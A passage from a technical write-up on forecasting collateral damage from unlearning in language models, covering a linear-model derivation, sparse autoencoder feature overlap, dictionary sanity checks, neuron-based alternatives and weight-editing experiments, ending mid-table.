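Let $r_f = x_f \cdot \theta - y_f$ be the current error on that point. A step of size $\eta$ adds $2\eta\, r_f\, x_f$ to the weights, so the weights only ever move along $x_f$. The error on the deleted point grows by a factor of $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f \rVert^2$ at each step. The error on any other point $x_q$ changes by $2\eta\, r_f \langle x_q, x_f \rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Adding up $T$ steps gives

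$$r_q^{(T)} = e_q + \langle x_q, x_f \rangle\, k_T\, e_f, \qquad k_T = \frac{(1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f \rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f \rVert^2},$$

with $e_q$ and $e_f$ the errors before the edit.

The last step is to square this and average over the noise in the data, which has variance $\sigma^2$. In a large training set the two original errors are almost uncorrelated, so their product averages out to nearly nothing. Retraining without one point among thousands also hardly changes the model. What remains is the extra loss compared with a retrained model:

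$$\text{excess loss} \approx \langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2\, k_T^2\, \sigma^2.$$

With $\lVert x_f \rVert = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and five steps, the loss rises by $1.42\sigma^2$ at a point whose inner product with $x_f$ is 0.8 and by $0.35\sigma^2$ at a point where it is 0.4, so halving the inner product cuts the damage to a quarter. Five more steps multiply both increases by about 12 but leave their order unchanged, as a ranking forecast requires.

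Because of the square, a point with a cosine of $-0.8$ is damaged exactly as much as one at $0.8$, but the centroid forecast, which ranks by cosine, would rank it the safest of all. In this model, only points at right angles to $x_f$ are safe.

Dolgova and Stich extend the analysis to unlearning that trains a classifier on random labels for the forget set. With several deleted points, the damage at $x_q$ depends on how much of $x_q$ lies in the space that those points span. Ordinary training on the retained data can then restore correct predictions on the retained examples, but the classifier can still misclassify new examples with a component in that space. A developer who checks only the texts used to protect the model would miss this damage.

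Their experiments use images. After they deleted the 9s from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. In the couch experiment described earlier, the model's predictions after deletion differed more from the retrained model's on pictures more similar to the deleted couches, whether retained or new. A method called influence unlearning came within 0.6 points of the retrained model's overall test accuracy but fell 17.6 points short on couches. The pattern also held for five other classes and for a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers.

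"Closest" here means closest in the classifier's own representation. Dolgova and Stich measure similarity between activations in the layer just before the output, which they explicitly distinguish from similarity between the inputs. This is consistent with the theory, where $x$ is whatever vector the trained weights multiply. In a language model, that vector is an internal activation, not the output of a separate embedding model.

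This makes the paper better evidence for forecasts from internal similarity than for the text baseline. It supports the text baseline only to the extent that text similarities in the embedding model match those in the edited model. Both models will mostly place virology closer to bioweapons than contract law, but it is much less certain that they will match on immunology and anatomy. The derivation also assumes the vectors stay fixed, but a deep network's representations change during editing, so the squared inner product gives a reason to expect a trend but not a formula for the size of the loss.

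Knowing where damage will occur can already help reduce it. Dolgova and Stich picked the 1,000 retained pictures closest to the deleted pictures of couches, trained a small network on them, and used its predictions on the deleted pictures as the targets for unlearning. Across four standard measures, the edited model differed from the retrained one by 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.6 for the next best method. The small network recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model and 0.3% for a small network trained on randomly chosen pictures. Part of that last difference is trivial, because a random sample contains very few couches to learn from.

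### Choosing which facts to recheck

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea earlier, to find the facts that a knowledge edit had disturbed without testing every available fact. Its method, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), retests only the facts whose embeddings are close to that of the edited fact. The usual alternative was to follow links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts, for example from an edited city to its country and mayor.

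Wang and colleagues tested text similarity as a predictor on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 30,000 facts. After a single edit with ROME, perplexity rose by 1.05 on the facts most similar to the edited one and fell by 0.96 on facts with no similarity link to it. When facts were grouped by distance in the knowledge graph instead, the pattern reversed, with perplexity falling by 2.20 on the nearest facts and rising by 4.69 on unconnected ones. They report that GIE finds 90% of the total effect with 10% of the computation.

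Similarity stopped helping to predict the damage once the edits became destructive. After 50 ROME edits to scattered facts, perplexity had risen by 981 on the most similar facts and by 995 on the unlinked ones. By then the model was producing repetitive nonsense, so rechecking any set of facts would have revealed the damage.

GIE is also an uncertain precedent for the text baseline. Its formula computes similarity from the output of the language model being edited, and Wang and colleagues name no separate embedding model. If they used none, GIE is another case of internal similarity.

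### Distant damage and differences between algorithms

A text-similarity forecast doesn't change with the algorithm used for the edit, but the damage does. On Qwen, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set to 12.85 times its original value, while NPO and UNDIAL kept it at or below 1.65 times on both models. Much of this is a difference in strength, which $\rho$ divides out. How the damage varies with distance from the edited subject also depends on the algorithm. Among the methods that Rinberg and colleagues compared, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) let accuracy recover smoothly with distance from hazardous biology. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text to keep, caused steep losses at every distance, so a distant subject that is safe under ELM can be badly damaged under TAR.

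Su and colleagues get around this by fitting a separate forecaster to each combination of model and algorithm. This works, but each forecaster requires 100 unlearning runs, and each run produces about 15 gigabytes of saved weights. Only the centroid ranking on its own lets a developer make a forecast without any trial edits.

Damage far from the forget set is harder to predict. Text similarity predicts that distant topics will be damaged less than near ones, which is usually true, but it doesn't help much in identifying which distant topics will be damaged. In Su and colleagues' results, some pairs of unrelated topics showed clearly more damage than others. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that gradient-based unlearning may suppress two subjects together because they often appeared together in the training data, even if the subjects are unrelated. Shared features are another possible cause.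 Forgetting between texts that look unrelated has also led researchers to examine gradients and hidden representations.

Some evidence, however, favours the baseline. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much further on the original hazardous questions than on new questions about the same topics in different words. If unlearning acts largely on particular phrasings, it makes sense to measure similarity in wording. They also repeated their tests on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and each method's curve of damage against distance was nearly the same as on Llama. The average curve therefore depends on the method and text distance, and hardly at all on the particular model's internals. To improve on the baseline, a forecast from features has to predict how damage differs between subjects at the same distance, which the averages hide.

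## Checking whether a dictionary is good enough to forecast from

A forecast based on SAE features applies to the model only if those features reflect the model itself. An SAE is a separately trained network, and some of what it learns may come from its random starting weights, its size or its training text. A developer can check for this before making any edit.

### Coverage

The usual measure of how much of the activations a dictionary accounts for is explained variance,

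$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report 0.85 for an SAE they trained on Gemma-2-2B. The missing 15% is larger than it sounds, because variance is a squared quantity. The error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ is typically $\sqrt{0.15} = 0.39$ times as long as the activation measured from its mean.

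*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) expressed the loss in performance in terms of training compute. Replacing a model's activations at just one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was a rough extrapolation from scaling curves and applied to the dictionaries of the time.

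A forecast needs the explained variance on the forget set and on each evaluation set separately. A dictionary can reconstruct general web text well and virology badly. To see what goes wrong then, take the activation $x_f$ of a forget-set text and the activation $x_e$ of an evaluation text, and split each into its reconstruction and its error:

$$x_f \cdot x_e = \hat{x}_f \cdot \hat{x}_e + \left(\hat{x}_f \cdot e_e + e_f \cdot \hat{x}_e + e_f \cdot e_e\right).$$

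In Dolgova and Stich's linear model, damage depends on the left-hand side of the equation, but feature overlap can reflect only the first term on the right. The forecast will be less reliable for subjects where the errors are larger, and identifying those subjects requires measuring the errors.

A dictionary can also have good average coverage and still miss nearly all rare features. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. A few of the features were common and most were rare. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The specialised knowledge that unlearning targets is rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary may well miss its features.

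Real activations differ from these artificial ones, in which every feature was independent of the others. But the experiment does show that high explained variance doesn't prove a dictionary has found the right features.

Reconstruction error can also distort the measurement of damage. If a researcher removes a feature by replacing the activation with a reconstruction that lacks it, comparing the result with the original model counts the whole reconstruction error as an effect of that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the result with a run that uses the full reconstruction, so that the two runs differ only in the feature. The other solution is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation, leaving the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct unchanged.

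### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones. Suppose a small dictionary has a single feature for viruses, and a larger one has separate features for animal viruses and plant viruses. A forget set about human pathogens and an evaluation set about crop diseases share the virus feature in the small dictionary but share neither feature in the large one. The forecast changes from high overlap to none, even though the damage is the same because the model and the edit are the same.

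The large dictionary understates the overlap if the model processes all viruses in much the same way, and the small dictionary overstates it if the model processes them separately.

One remedy is to compare directions instead of counting shared features. With $a_i$ and $b_j$ the average strengths of features $i$ and $j$ on the two sets, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ their decoder directions, the overlap becomes

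$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j).$$

If the animal-virus and plant-virus features each have strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.9, the count of shared features is 0 but this sum is 0.9. However, the sum equals the inner product of the two sets' average reconstructions, leaving out the decoder's constant, so it is close to comparing activations directly, which doesn't require a dictionary. A developer who wants to keep the individual features can instead repeat the forecast with dictionaries of several widths. Duan compared widths in this way for steering.

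Feature absorption is a subtler problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". The general feature may be inactive on "lion" because the specific feature has absorbed the information that the word starts with L. Similarly, a general feature for pathogens could be inactive on "anthrax". A forget set full of text about anthrax would then seem not to share the pathogen feature with a medical exam, so their overlap would look too small.

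Absorption can also make overlap look too large, at least when a forecast counts only the features that contribute to an answer. The direction of the "lion" feature now has to contain both the animal and the first letter. A spelling test and a zoology test would both depend on this feature, but on different parts of it. If the letter and the animal had separate features, the forecast would have found no overlap.

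How common these problems are depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries split features more than ReLU ones. They found no absorption in their own dictionaries, which they trained on the output of feed-forward layers. But they note that researchers have mostly used the available test for absorption on the residual stream, the running sum of activations passed from layer to layer.

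### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose also trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. In Pythia-160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

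Some of the features that didn't reappear under a different seed were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared only in that dictionary. Agreement between seeds was higher for smaller dictionaries, longer training and ReLU SAEs.

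A developer who compares public dictionaries can easily miss this instability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection for the Gemma 2 models. Agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

The unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to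 respond to capital letters, punctuation or word fragments.

That suggests giving stable features more weight in a forecast. This is somewhat risky, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effects on general text, and a feature that hardly matters there could matter a great deal on a narrow forget set. They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. The sum over directions given above is less sensitive to how each SAE divides that region than a count of shared features is.

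### Does an ablation carry over?

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different inputs, so a close match in direction doesn't guarantee that ablating them has the same effect. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into a vector for each patch. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's final output.

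If $\delta_1$ is the change from the first ablation and $\delta_2$ the change from the second, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of test images. The ablation carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the first change. A second ablation with no effect at all would have an error of 1. One with an effect in the right direction but half the size has an error of exactly 0.25, so it just passes. If the effects have the same size, they may differ in direction by up to 29 degrees.

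| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 70% |

Li chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring these settings. A different bound changes the shares but not the order of the settings. With a bound of 0.5, the share in the first row rises only to 16%, so most failures there are not near misses.

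As a control, Li matched the same features into SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. This confirms that pairs don't pass by luck, but geometry almost guarantees the result. Among 6,144 random directions in these models' 768 dimensions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.15, far too low for the two to add similar vectors. No pair passed in a harder control either, which kept the trained features and shuffled the matches.

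Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li tested two cheaper rules for predicting which pairs would pass. The cosine rule uses only the SAEs' weights. It predicts a pass if the two decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.96 and the two encoder directions a cosine of at least 0.71. The layer rule compares what the two features add at the edited layer, without running the layers after it. Its error is

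$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' strengths across all image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The rule predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25. For two equally strong features with $c = 0.98$, the error is 0.14 if $\rho = 0.95$ and 0.43 if $\rho = 0.80$. The second pair fails because the features are too often active in different places, although their directions are almost identical.

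In each setting, the cosine rule misjudged about 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, and the layer rule misjudged about 23 to 34. Always predicting failure would misjudge 304 pairs in the first setting. At that setting's layer, the layer rule added a hundredth of a second per pair, while the full test took about one second. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it still made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features. It can miss changes in the later layers. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and this gap persisted on a third set of images.

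These percentages come from image models and single-feature ablations, so they may not apply to language models. A forecast also doesn't need every feature to recur across seeds, as long as the ranking of subjects stays the same. The most direct check is therefore to compute the whole forecast with dictionaries trained from several seeds and correlate the rankings. If virology ranks first with one seed and fifth with another, the forecast depends more on the dictionary than on the model.

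### Random dictionaries as a control

Even a stable forecast may depend little on what the SAE has learned. To test how much learning contributes to the standard scores, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and training changes only the encoder and the constants. With a frozen encoder, the response patterns stay random, and training changes the thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, training can change each direction, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

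They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on four tests. The first is explained variance. The second measures how well a language model, given a written description of a feature, can tell which passages activate it. The third, probing, tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a positive review. The fourth, editing, transfers feature strengths from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The editing score rewards both the intended change and the absence of other changes, so it partly measures collateral damage.

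| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that a dictionary is good, and they describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. Their conclusion seems right, but "random" understates how much the best baseline has learned. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value can move up to 37 degrees away from it, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free for learning. That is a lot of freedom in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

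The stricter baselines did clearly worse on explained variance and editing, the two tests that matter most here. With a frozen decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, they were 0.60 and 0.63. Probing hardly distinguished these baselines from the trained SAE, and at one sparsity setting the frozen decoder matched its score of 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

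The natural control for a forecast is to compute feature overlap with a frozen-decoder SAE, whose dictionary is random, and score it against the same measured damage. The random dictionary may well do better than chance, because texts with similar activations tend to activate the same random features. If it ranks the damage as well as the trained dictionary does, the forecast works by general similarity between activations, and the learned features add nothing. The forecast could still be useful, but there would be no basis for explaining it in terms of named features.

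### Neurons instead of features

These checks would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons could serve as the dictionary. The standard objection to using neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding for this reason, and cited one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing neurons, is still based on this view. SAE features are meant to solve this problem but do so only partly. Hoang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which SAEs fully recover single-meaning features only if those features are extremely sparse.

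*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of that evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. It argues that many apparent mixtures arise when neurons start with one idea and expand to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

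Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

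The evidence is firmer that a model uses relatively few of its neurons at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a Qwen model made up of many specialised "expert" subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The study also found that most neurons have one dominant role but some are genuinely polysemantic.

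Other models need a larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 38% of its neurons on each token, or about 14,000. The largest needed only 21.5%, but it has so many more neurons that this came to about 286,000. Even per layer, these counts are far higher than the few dozen features an SAE typically activates. The study measured sparsity and did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one job.

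Forecasting damage requires evidence about what each neuron does to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But unrelated facts can depend on the same neuron even when it contributes only one concept. In their main example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Suppressing that neuron to remove hacking knowledge could therefore weaken an answer about the Bible.

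A forecast from shared neurons could predict that loss, but one from text similarity would be unlikely to. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a layer's neurons account for its output exactly, with no reconstruction error. Using neurons also avoids a second training run, whose results could depend on the seed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

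Neurons don't cover everything, because attention layers also write to the residual stream. Most neurons are at least slightly active on any text, so a forecast has to ignore weak activations, or nearly every pair of texts will seem to overlap. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, which suggests a threshold. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Changing one shared neuron, like the one for "John", may therefore do little harm by itself, so a forecast should add up the overlap across all the neurons that contribute to an answer.

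## Forecasting unlearning damage from shared features

A forecast from shared features requires running each text once through the model and its SAE, but no trial edit.

### Measuring overlap

The developer first records how strongly each feature activates on every token of the forget set and of each evaluation set. The developer then drops features that are active on nearly all of a broad sample of ordinary text, because they would make any two texts look related.

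A forecast should use a loose cutoff for how often a feature can be active on ordinary text. When Farrell and colleagues chose features to clamp, they suggested discarding any feature active on more than about 1% of Wikipedia text, which makes sense for an edit that shouldn't affect the model's behavior on such text. But a forecast needs many of the features this rule discards, because a feature that is active on 5% of ordinary text and also on the forget set is a likely source of damage.

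Let $F$ be the remaining features that are active on the forget set and $E$ those active on an evaluation set. The simplest measure of overlap is intersection over union, also called Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F \cup E|}.$$

It is 0 if the sets share no features and 1 if they activate exactly the same ones. A weighted version uses the average strengths $a_i$ on the forget set and $b_i$ on the evaluation set, so that faint features count for less:

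$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

The unweighted version also needs a rule for when a feature counts as active on a whole set of texts. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, count a feature if its average strength is above zero, so activity on a single token can be enough. By this rule, the texts to forget and the texts to keep shared 96–97% of their features in GPT-2 Small regardless of dictionary size, which leaves almost no room to rank evaluation sets by overlap.

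Both formulas also treat the two sets symmetrically, although only performance on the evaluation set is at risk. Suppose the evaluation set activates 10 features, and the forget set activates 100, including those 10. Intersection over union is 0.1, even though the edit could disturb all 10 features. Dividing the number of shared features by $|E|$, the number the evaluation set activates, gives 1, which describes the risk better.

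### Weighting features by their effect

A text can activate a feature strongly and lose little without it. To allow for this, multiply the feature's average strength on the evaluation set, $b_i$, by $s_i$, the rise in the evaluation loss for each unit of strength removed. The forecast for an edit that removes a set of features $R$ is then

$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i \in R} b_i\, s_i.$$

In a hypothetical example, an edit removes features A, B and C, which have average strengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 on the forget set. The developer wants to know whether the edit will damage the model's biology or law capabilities more.

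| Feature | Strength on biology | Loss per unit, biology | Strength on law | Loss per unit, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The forecast depends on the measure:

| Measure | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Weighted overlap, $J_w$ | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Summed strength | 1.7 | 1.2 |
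| Effect-weighted sum, $\hat{D}$ | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The first three measures rank biology as more at risk than law, and the last ranks law as more at risk. Biology activates all three features but depends little on any of them. Law depends heavily on feature C, which accounts for 0.40 of its predicted loss of 0.41. For example, feature C might track conditions and exceptions in long sentences, which are common in laboratory protocols but essential in statutes.

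The most direct way to estimate $s_i$ is to ablate each feature and rerun the evaluation set, which is slow for thousands of features. A gradient approximates $s_i$ for all of them at once. Removing feature $i$ from an activation $h$ changes it by $-b_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction, so to first order the loss rises by $-b_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_h L)$. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use the same kind of approximation to score the connections between a model's components. They checked the scores by corrupting the highest-scoring connections, which harmed performance far more than corrupting the same number of random ones.

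It is better to multiply strength by effect on each token and then average, because a feature may be strongest on tokens where it makes no difference. The sum also assumes that the features' effects add up. If two features can substitute for each other, removing one may do no damage while removing both does a lot.

### Activation and effect in a real model

Hoang and colleagues tested how closely features' activity corresponds to their effects in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes a feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the model's output.

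Four of their five tasks depend on information in the prompt. The model has to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, assign arbitrary labels to groups of words, apply rules about fictional categories, or translate a word after seeing examples. For each of these tasks, they selected the features that were consistently active on at least 90% of the examples across different prompt templates. This gave 4 to 78 features per task and SAE. The fifth task is to recall which country a city is in.

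The largest overlap between two tasks was 0.40, between copying and labelling in the TopK SAE. These tasks had 5 and 9 features and shared 4 of their 10 distinct features. If they had shared one fewer, the overlap would have been 3 out of 11, or 0.27. In the ReLU SAE, no two of the four tasks overlapped by more than 0.13, although the model and prompts were the same. The choice of dictionary can therefore change the overlap as much as the choice of task does. The four prompt-based tasks shared no features with the factual task, whose features the researchers selected by a different procedure.

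They then removed each task's features together and tested the model on examples it had previously answered correctly. Removing the nine TopK features for labelling cut accuracy on that task from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. A forecast based on summed strength would predict about the same damage in both cases, but removing the selected features reduced accuracy by almost 13 times as much. The match can't be perfect, since every feature that met the 90% rule was already in the selected set, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from small differences in activity.

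The selected features also did more damage than the controls in the other 11 combinations of task and SAE. The drops ranged from 4.3 points, for copying with the ReLU SAE, to 82.1 points, for the fictional rules with the Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE.

These experiments measure how much a task depends on its own features. Measuring collateral damage would have required removing the labelling features and testing copying, which shares four of them. If copying then failed more often than tasks that share none, this would be direct evidence for the shared-feature hypothesis.

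### Features without a stable effect

FEGA also measures whether removing a feature has the same effect each time. If $\Delta_c$ is the change in the logits when the feature is removed in context $c$, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \frac{\Delta_c \cdot \Delta_{c'}}{\lVert \Delta_c \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_{c'} \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if every removal moves the logits in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues applied this test, and others for weaker patterns, to every feature with measurable effects in at least eight contexts. The table gives the results for the city–country task.

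| SAE | Features tested | One stable direction | Looser low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Stable directions were just as unusual in the prompt-based tasks, where only 3 of the 239 selected features had one.

A developer therefore has to measure a feature's effect on each evaluation set separately, rather than once on general text. A feature labelled "France" may help the model predict the name of a country in one sentence and a language in another. In the example above, the damage from removing a unit of feature C is 0.02 on biology and 0.40 on law.

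Effect weighting could still work despite this result, because removing a feature can consistently harm a task even when it changes the logits in different directions on different prompts. In a copying task, removing a feature might lower the logit of the correct answer, which is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. None of the nine labelling features had one stable direction, yet removing them ruined performance on the task. Effect weighting needs only the rise in loss, which may be much more stable than the full pattern of logit changes.

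### Overlap and selectivity

Hatua and colleagues come closest to testing whether feature overlap predicts collateral damage. They fine-tuned four small models on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, then suppressed the features that were more active on one author than on the others. They repeated this at every layer with dictionaries of 4,000 to 64,000 features, and averaged the overlap over 19 authors.

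The main score is selectivity, the rise in loss on the author to be forgotten divided by the rise on the authors to be retained. The table compares the smallest and largest dictionaries. Overlap here is intersection over union among the 2,048 features that most favour the author to be forgotten.

| Smallest → largest dictionary | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
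| Feature overlap | 0.885 → 0.995 | 0.972 → 0.455 | 0.899 → 0.468 | 0.909 → 0.739 |
| Selectivity | 2.34 → 2.03 | 2.55 → 3.48 | 1.08 → 5.52 | 3.08 → 6.06 |
| Rise in median perplexity, retained authors | 42.1 → 10.3 | 7.0 → 1.4 | 12.7 → 21.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, selectivity improved in the three models where overlap fell and worsened slightly in the one where overlap rose. This fits the shared-feature hypothesis, but the two measures did not always move in opposite directions. In Llama, going from 4,000 to 16,000 features raised both overlap, from 0.909 to 0.953, and selectivity, from 3.08 to 4.35.

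The bottom row is worse for the hypothesis because damage to the retained authors moved in the opposite direction to overlap in three of the four models. In Llama, overlap fell while damage rose almost eightfold, probably because the edit became much stronger. The rise in perplexity on the forgotten authors went from 8.2 to 132.7. Overlap seems to be related to how precisely an edit works, but it is a poor guide to total damage unless the strength of the edit is held constant.

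Changing the dictionary also changes which features the edit suppresses, so these results come from different edits, not from one edit tested on several subjects. The experiment therefore can't show which of 50 subjects a particular edit will hurt most, which is what a developer who has already chosen an edit needs to know.

Reconstruction error may also explain some of the selectivity. Hatua and colleagues replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the result with the original model, so reconstruction error counted as damage. They trained the SAEs on the part of TOFU reserved for retained authors. If the SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately for text about the other authors, the edit would look selective even without suppressing any features.

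### When unlearning changes the weights

Clamping is the easiest kind of unlearning to forecast from features, because the developer knows exactly how it changes the edited layer and is uncertain only about how later layers will respond. Most unlearning methods instead train the weights, and the resulting change may not correspond to any feature.

A single weight matrix $W$ is enough to show the difference. Let $x_f$ be its input for a forget-set token and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. One step of gradient ascent, with step size $\eta$, adds $\eta\, g\, x_f^{\top}$ to $W$. For an evaluation token with input $x_e$, the output then changes by

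$$\eta\,(x_f \cdot x_e)\,g.$$

As in Dolgova and Stich's linear model, the size of this change depends on the inner product of the two inputs, which feature overlap can approximate. The direction $g$ depends on the loss and needn't match the decoder direction of any feature. Overlap can help predict which texts the update will affect, but not how it will affect them.

Targeting chosen features during training doesn't solve the problem. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked words. At each of three layers, they picked the 64 features most selective for text about cyberattacks over ordinary text, then trained the weights to shrink the model's activations along those features' directions.

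| Directions suppressed | Hazardous cyber questions, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Chosen features | 26.8 | 60.3 |
| Random features from the same SAE | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |

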